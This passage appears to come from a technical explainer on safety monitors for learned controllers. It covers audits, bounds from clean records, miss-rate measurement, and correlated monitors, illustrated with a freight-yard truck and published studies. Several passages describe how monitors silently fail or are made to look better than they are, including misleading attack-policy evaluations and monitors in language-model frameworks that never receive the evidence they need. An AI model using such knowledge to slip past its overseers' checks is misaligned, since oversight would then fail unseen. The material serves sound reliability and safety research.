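The truck's fallback relies on the same worn brakes, so the alarm must come early enough for the yard to limit the truck's speed. On day 100 the limit would be 8.9 m/s, a speed from which the worn brakes can stop the truck in 10 metres. To set this limit, the yard would need an estimate of the deceleration the brakes can still deliver, which an alarm that reports only a change in the brakes does not provide. Without that estimate, the yard would need a limit low enough for the weakest brakes it considers possible, which would be 8.4 m/s if those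 brakes deliver only 3.5 m/s².

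## Measuring real outcomes and the monitor's own miss rate

Some faults leave no trace in the data that monitors read, so finding them takes outside evidence, such as a person opening a trailer or a brake test that the yard runs whether or not anything seems wrong. Operators also need outside evidence to learn how often a monitor misses failures, because its alarm log doesn't record the failures it misses.

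### Audits of the true objective

Inspecting a random sample of trailers directly measures damage, which the delivery count leaves out. If 1 per cent of trailers arrive damaged and inspectors open 100 a month, they have a 37 per cent chance of finding no damage that month (all the yard's numbers are illustrative). If they open 300, that chance falls to 5 per cent. The results become less informative if the yard also trains the controller on them, because the controller may then learn to avoid only the damage that inspectors look for.

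Claims from cargo owners cover every trailer but arrive late. If a claim takes 30 working days and the yard moves 200 trailers a day, a faulty new version of the controller handles 6,000 trailers before the first claims arrive. Some owners never complain, and a change in how many complain can look like a change in damage. Shock recorders in a few trailers would give faster evidence without using the truck's own sensors. No audit can show whether the previous controller would have done better on the same day.

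Deliberate tests look for faults that routine operation does not reveal. *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* (2015) compares ways to calculate the reliability of safety equipment. It divides dangerous failures into those that online diagnostics detect, those that only a scheduled test detects, and those that appear only when someone needs the equipment.

How long a fault stays hidden depends on how often the test runs and which faults it can reveal. Suppose a truck has, on average, one sudden brake fault every 1,000 days that its diagnostics miss, and the yard tests the brakes by making the truck brake hard every 10 days. If the test revealed every such fault, each would stay hidden for about 5 days on average, and the truck would have a hidden fault about 0.5 per cent of the time.

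Suppose the test misses one fault in ten, for example because it never uses a heavy trailer, and those faults last until an overhaul every 500 days. They last 250 days on average, so the truck has one of them about 2.5 per cent of the time. Running the same test every day would hardly reduce this risk, whereas adding a test with a heavy trailer might remove most of it.

### How many clean cases are enough

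A clean record limits how high the harm rate can plausibly be. If each case causes harm with probability $\varepsilon$, independently of the others, the chance of $n$ clean cases in a row is $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which this chance equals 5 per cent:

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \varepsilon \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from $-\ln 0.05 \approx 3.0$. Showing that fewer than 1 trailer in 10,000 comes to harm therefore takes about 30,000 cases without harm, or about 47,000 cases in total if one harm occurs.

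A short record without failures is weak evidence of a low failure rate. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) applies the formula to software agents that are allowed to act unattended after people have approved several of their actions in a row. Ten consecutive approvals are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26 per cent. Even at a rate of 0.5 per cent per action, 1,000 unattended actions have a 99.3 per cent chance of at least one failure. The paper adds that approvals measure the failure rate under human review, but the operator needs to know the rate without it.

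Repeated tests may also be less independent than they look. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that doubts about independence can eventually undermine confidence in a bound of 1 in 10,000, even if no test ever fails. A long run without failures could come from a reliable program or from an unreliable one whose successes come in long streaks. A few isolated failures can therefore increase confidence in the bound, because they are evidence against such streaks.

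The system must also stay the same while the cases accumulate. At 200 trailers a day, 30,000 cases take 150 working days. Unserviced brakes would lose 1.5 m/s² of deceleration in that time, so the first and last cases would not come from the same system.

A software update causes the same problem immediately. Suppose the yard has 27,000 clean cases before an update and 3,000 after it. Pooling them gives a bound of 1 in 10,000 on the harm rate, but the cases since the update support a bound of only 1 in 1,000. If the update had raised the harm rate to 1 in 2,000, there would still be a 22 per cent chance of seeing no harm in 3,000 cases. A yard that updates its controller every 20 working days collects at most 4,000 cases per version, which can support a bound of only about 1 in 1,300.

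Evidence from before the record began can reduce the number of clean cases needed. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, use conservative Bayesian inference, which finds the least favourable starting beliefs consistent with what an assessor can justify. By their formula, an assessor who is already 90 per cent confident that a component is almost perfect needs only about 7,500 clean cases to be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. They also describe earlier methods for carrying evidence across an update. One of these assumes that the update was an improvement, which is difficult to establish for a learned controller with a separate monitor.

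### Counting the misses

Measuring a monitor's miss rate requires establishing which situations were dangerous without relying on the monitor's own score. Salako and Muhammad recommend logging every decision, with the software version and the data needed to judge it later. If the monitor allowed an action, the record of what followed may show whether that was right. If it intervened, it changed what followed, so a safe outcome after braking does not prove that braking was necessary. Analysts then have to reconstruct what would have happened without the intervention, so their answer depends on a simulation.

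The miss rate also depends on the denominator. Salako and Muhammad's worked example has two misses in 50,000 decisions, or 0.004 per cent. But if only 20 of those decisions involved a real danger, the monitor missed 10 per cent of the dangers.

The log should also record whether each error was a miss or a false alarm. Salako and Muhammad consider a cautious assessor whose assumptions allow that a good monitor might almost never make one of the two kinds of error. After a single miss, this assessor has to consider that a good monitor would almost never have missed, so the guaranteed confidence falls to zero, and no number of clean decisions restores it. If the log records only "one failure", confidence can recover under the same assumptions after a finite number of clean decisions, so leaving out the kind of error makes the monitor look better.

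Real failures are usually too rare to give a precise miss rate, so developers also use artificial ones. The UK's AI Security Institute found in *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) that a monitor's measured miss rate depended strongly on which test cases were chosen.

Even an unrepresentative test can reveal that a monitor has stopped working. *Monitor-Validity Failures* (2026) reproduces 18 cases in software frameworks for language models where evidence of a planted violation did not reach the monitor or the decision it was supposed to trigger, but did in the repaired versions. Such a failure can happen without a crash and while the monitor is still in the configuration. If an update moved the truck's brake-pressure readings to a new data field, a monitor that still read the old field might never raise an alarm again. The yard could catch this by regularly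 running the monitor on a recording from a truck with worn brakes.

### A safer controller with a less effective monitor

A miss rate measured with one version of a controller may not hold for the next. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, tested this in a driving simulator. They trained a neural network to drive using reinforcement learning and saved it at five stages of training. The monitor, which used no machine learning, stayed the same throughout. It tracked obstacles using laser measurements, a data source separate from the controller's, and braked in an emergency.

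Each of the five controllers drove the same 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 starting points, four levels of traffic and four random seeds. In each scenario, the controller first drove without the monitor until it crashed or reached its destination. The researchers then replayed its recorded actions with the monitor on, but let the monitor brake only in the two seconds before a crash, because an early false alarm could have slowed the car and kept it from meeting the same hazard.

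The table compares the second controller with the fifth. A crash counts as missed if the monitor did not prevent it, whether it failed to detect the obstacle or braked without success.

| Traffic | Crashes per km, no monitor | Crashes missed | Crashes per km, with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 → 0.29 | 24% → 43% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 27% → 46% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
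| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 25% → 40% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 26% → 40% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

Further training made the controller alone safer at every traffic level, but the controller and monitor together crashed more often. An engineer who assumed a constant miss rate would have predicted an average of 0.107 crashes per kilometre for the fifth controller with its monitor, but the actual average was 0.174. The monitor still made every controller safer, and the fifth controller with the monitor crashed less often than the first.

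This happens because training changes the mix of dangers. Suppose the yard's monitor misses 10 per cent of dangers directly ahead of the truck and 80 per cent of those from the side. An early controller causes 90 dangers ahead and 10 from the side in a year, and the monitor misses 17 of the 100. After training, the controller causes 10 ahead and 25 from the side. The total has dropped by almost two-thirds, to 35, but the monitor now misses 21 of them.

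This result depends on the increase from 10 to 25. If training had removed dangers ahead and left those from the side unchanged, the miss rate would have risen but the number of accidents would have fallen. A higher miss rate therefore does not prove that the system has become more dangerous, so engineers have to measure the accident rate of the controller and monitor together.

Terrosi and colleagues present their result as proof that the effect can occur and make no claim about how common it is. They followed one training run, and even their best controller was far too dangerous for a real road. The monitor could not cause accidents in their set-up, although hard braking can lead to a rear-end collision. No direct replication seems to have appeared since.

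Later experiments show that one monitor can perform differently with different controllers. *OGAM* (2026) introduces a monitor that checks whether a robot policy attends to the right object. It detected between 87 and 100 per cent of failures when tested on four policies with the same nominal settings. In most of the failures it missed, the policy attended to the right object but failed physically, for example by missing its grasp. If a policy learned always to attend to the right object, most of its remaining failures would be physical, and the monitor's miss rate would rise.

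In *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026), a monitor that compares a program's behaviour with its normal runs missed 3 per cent of 295 failures in the Atari game Seaquest and 12 per cent of 34 failures in Kangaroo, another Atari game. It missed none of the 46 failures in a task that adjusts the capacity of a computing service, but by the formula used for clean cases, the true miss rate there could still be as high as 6 per cent.

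### Component errors and system failures

The size of a component's error is a poor guide to whether the whole system will fail, so engineers cannot rely on monitoring the least reliable component to avoid the expense of testing the whole system. Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal (2023), in *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers*, studied a simulated aircraft that taxis along a runway at 5 m/s. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from camera images, and a simple controller steers it towards the centre line.

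For each set of conditions, the researchers took a grid of about a million starting states, calculated whether the aircraft would leave the runway within eight seconds, and compared the results with the network's errors. The aircraft stayed on the runway in some states where the error was large and left it in some where the error was small. Changing the error threshold did not solve this problem, because a lower threshold flags more harmless errors and a higher one misses more dangerous ones.

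The effect of an error depends on where and when it occurs. If the yard truck's distance sensor reads 2 metres too long when the nearest obstacle is 60 metres away, the truck has time to correct the error, but at 11 metres the same error is twice the truck's buffer.

Disagreement among five versions of the network was not a reliable warning sign either. In some states all five were confidently wrong, and in others they disagreed although the aircraft was safe.

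Gupta and colleagues trained a detector on 240,000 images, which they labelled by whether the aircraft would leave the runway. In tests at a new time of day, some of them at two new airports, it caught 90 to 97 per cent of the dangerous images. Most of its mistakes involved states close to the boundary between safe and unsafe, where almost identical images can have different outcomes. It also did poorly on images with yellow runway lines, which were absent from its training data.

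Detecting most dangerous images did not prevent most failures. In one test, adding the detector and a fallback cut the share of starting states that led off the runway by less than a third, from 25.8 to 18.2 per cent. The fallback was weak because it lowered the speed by only 0.01 m/s for each flagged image. At 25 images a second, the aircraft would have needed 20 seconds to stop.

In a follow-up study, *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024), Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal added a guarantee on the detector's miss rate. Aiming to catch 99.5 per cent of dangerous images, they calibrated the detector's threshold on such images rather than on successful runs. This requires at least 199 known dangerous cases, which are easy to generate in a simulator but hard to collect in a freight yard.

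The guarantee covers only new images from the same conditions as the calibration images. At a new time of day, with two new airports among the five tested, the detector caught 99.2 per cent on average. Adding labelled images from the test conditions raised this to 99.5 per cent but lowered overall accuracy from 89.8 to 87.3 per cent, because the detector rejected more safe images.

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes judging a monitor by its effect on the whole system, measured by the safety it adds, the danger that remains and the useful operation lost because of it. This requires testing the complete system, which *Optimising the reliability that can be claimed for a software-based system* (2022) describes as the standard way to bound the failure probability of a software-based system. Where such tests are impractical, the second paper derives a cautious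 bound from separate tests of the components and a description of how their failures combine. This works when failure is clearly defined for each component, but whether a small position error counts as a failure can depend on where the aircraft is.

### Two monitors that miss the same failures

A second monitor reduces the miss rate only to the extent that it catches what the first one misses. If each misses a share $p$ of failures and their misses have correlation $\rho$, then

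$$P(\text{both miss}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p).$$

If two monitors each miss 10 per cent of failures, and their misses are independent, then 1 per cent of failures get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the share rises to $0.01 + 0.5 \times 0.09 = 0.055$, or 5.5 per cent. The second monitor then misses 55 per cent of the failures that get past the first, compared with 10 per cent of all failures.

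Monitors can have correlated misses even if they share no parts, because some failures are hard for any monitor to detect. Suppose two monitors each miss 2 per cent of easy failures and 82 per cent of hard ones, and one failure in ten is hard. Each misses 10 per cent overall. Even if their misses are independent within each group, both miss the same 6.8 per cent of all failures, and nearly all of those are hard.

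Engineers can reduce the correlation by removing shared causes. If they train one of the yard's monitors on logs from new trucks and another on logs from worn ones, the monitors won't both learn that brakes never weaken. A roadside radar can measure a truck's deceleration even if the truck's wheel sensors are faulty. A monitor based on a braking formula is unlikely to repeat a neural network's mistakes, unless someone fitted the formula to the same outdated measurements.

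None of these measures guarantees independence. *Dependability in Embedded Systems* (2024), a survey of fault tolerance, describes using several different software designs as "currently more of an art than a science". Terrosi and colleagues gave their monitor its own sensor and a different kind of program, but the monitor still became less effective as the controller changed.

Adding monitors helps less when their misses share a cause, just as adding sensors helps less when they share noise. Suppose each monitor misses 10 per cent of failures. If 4 per cent of failures escape every monitor, for example because all of them rely on the same clock, and the other misses are independent, then 4.4 per cent escape two monitors and 4.0 per cent escape three. To find out whether two monitors' misses are correlated, the yard has to test both on the same failures and count how many escape both. With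 a 10 per cent miss rate for each monitor, 200 test failures should produce about 2 joint misses if the monitors are independent and 11 if the correlation is 0.5. With only 20 test failures, the yard could not reliably tell the difference.

Monitors designed for different kinds of failure can together miss fewer failures than independent monitors, because each may catch what the other misses. But *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* acknowledges that Sentinel's two categories, erratic actions and stalled progress, may not cover every failure. The yard truck's worn brakes, for example, fall into neither.
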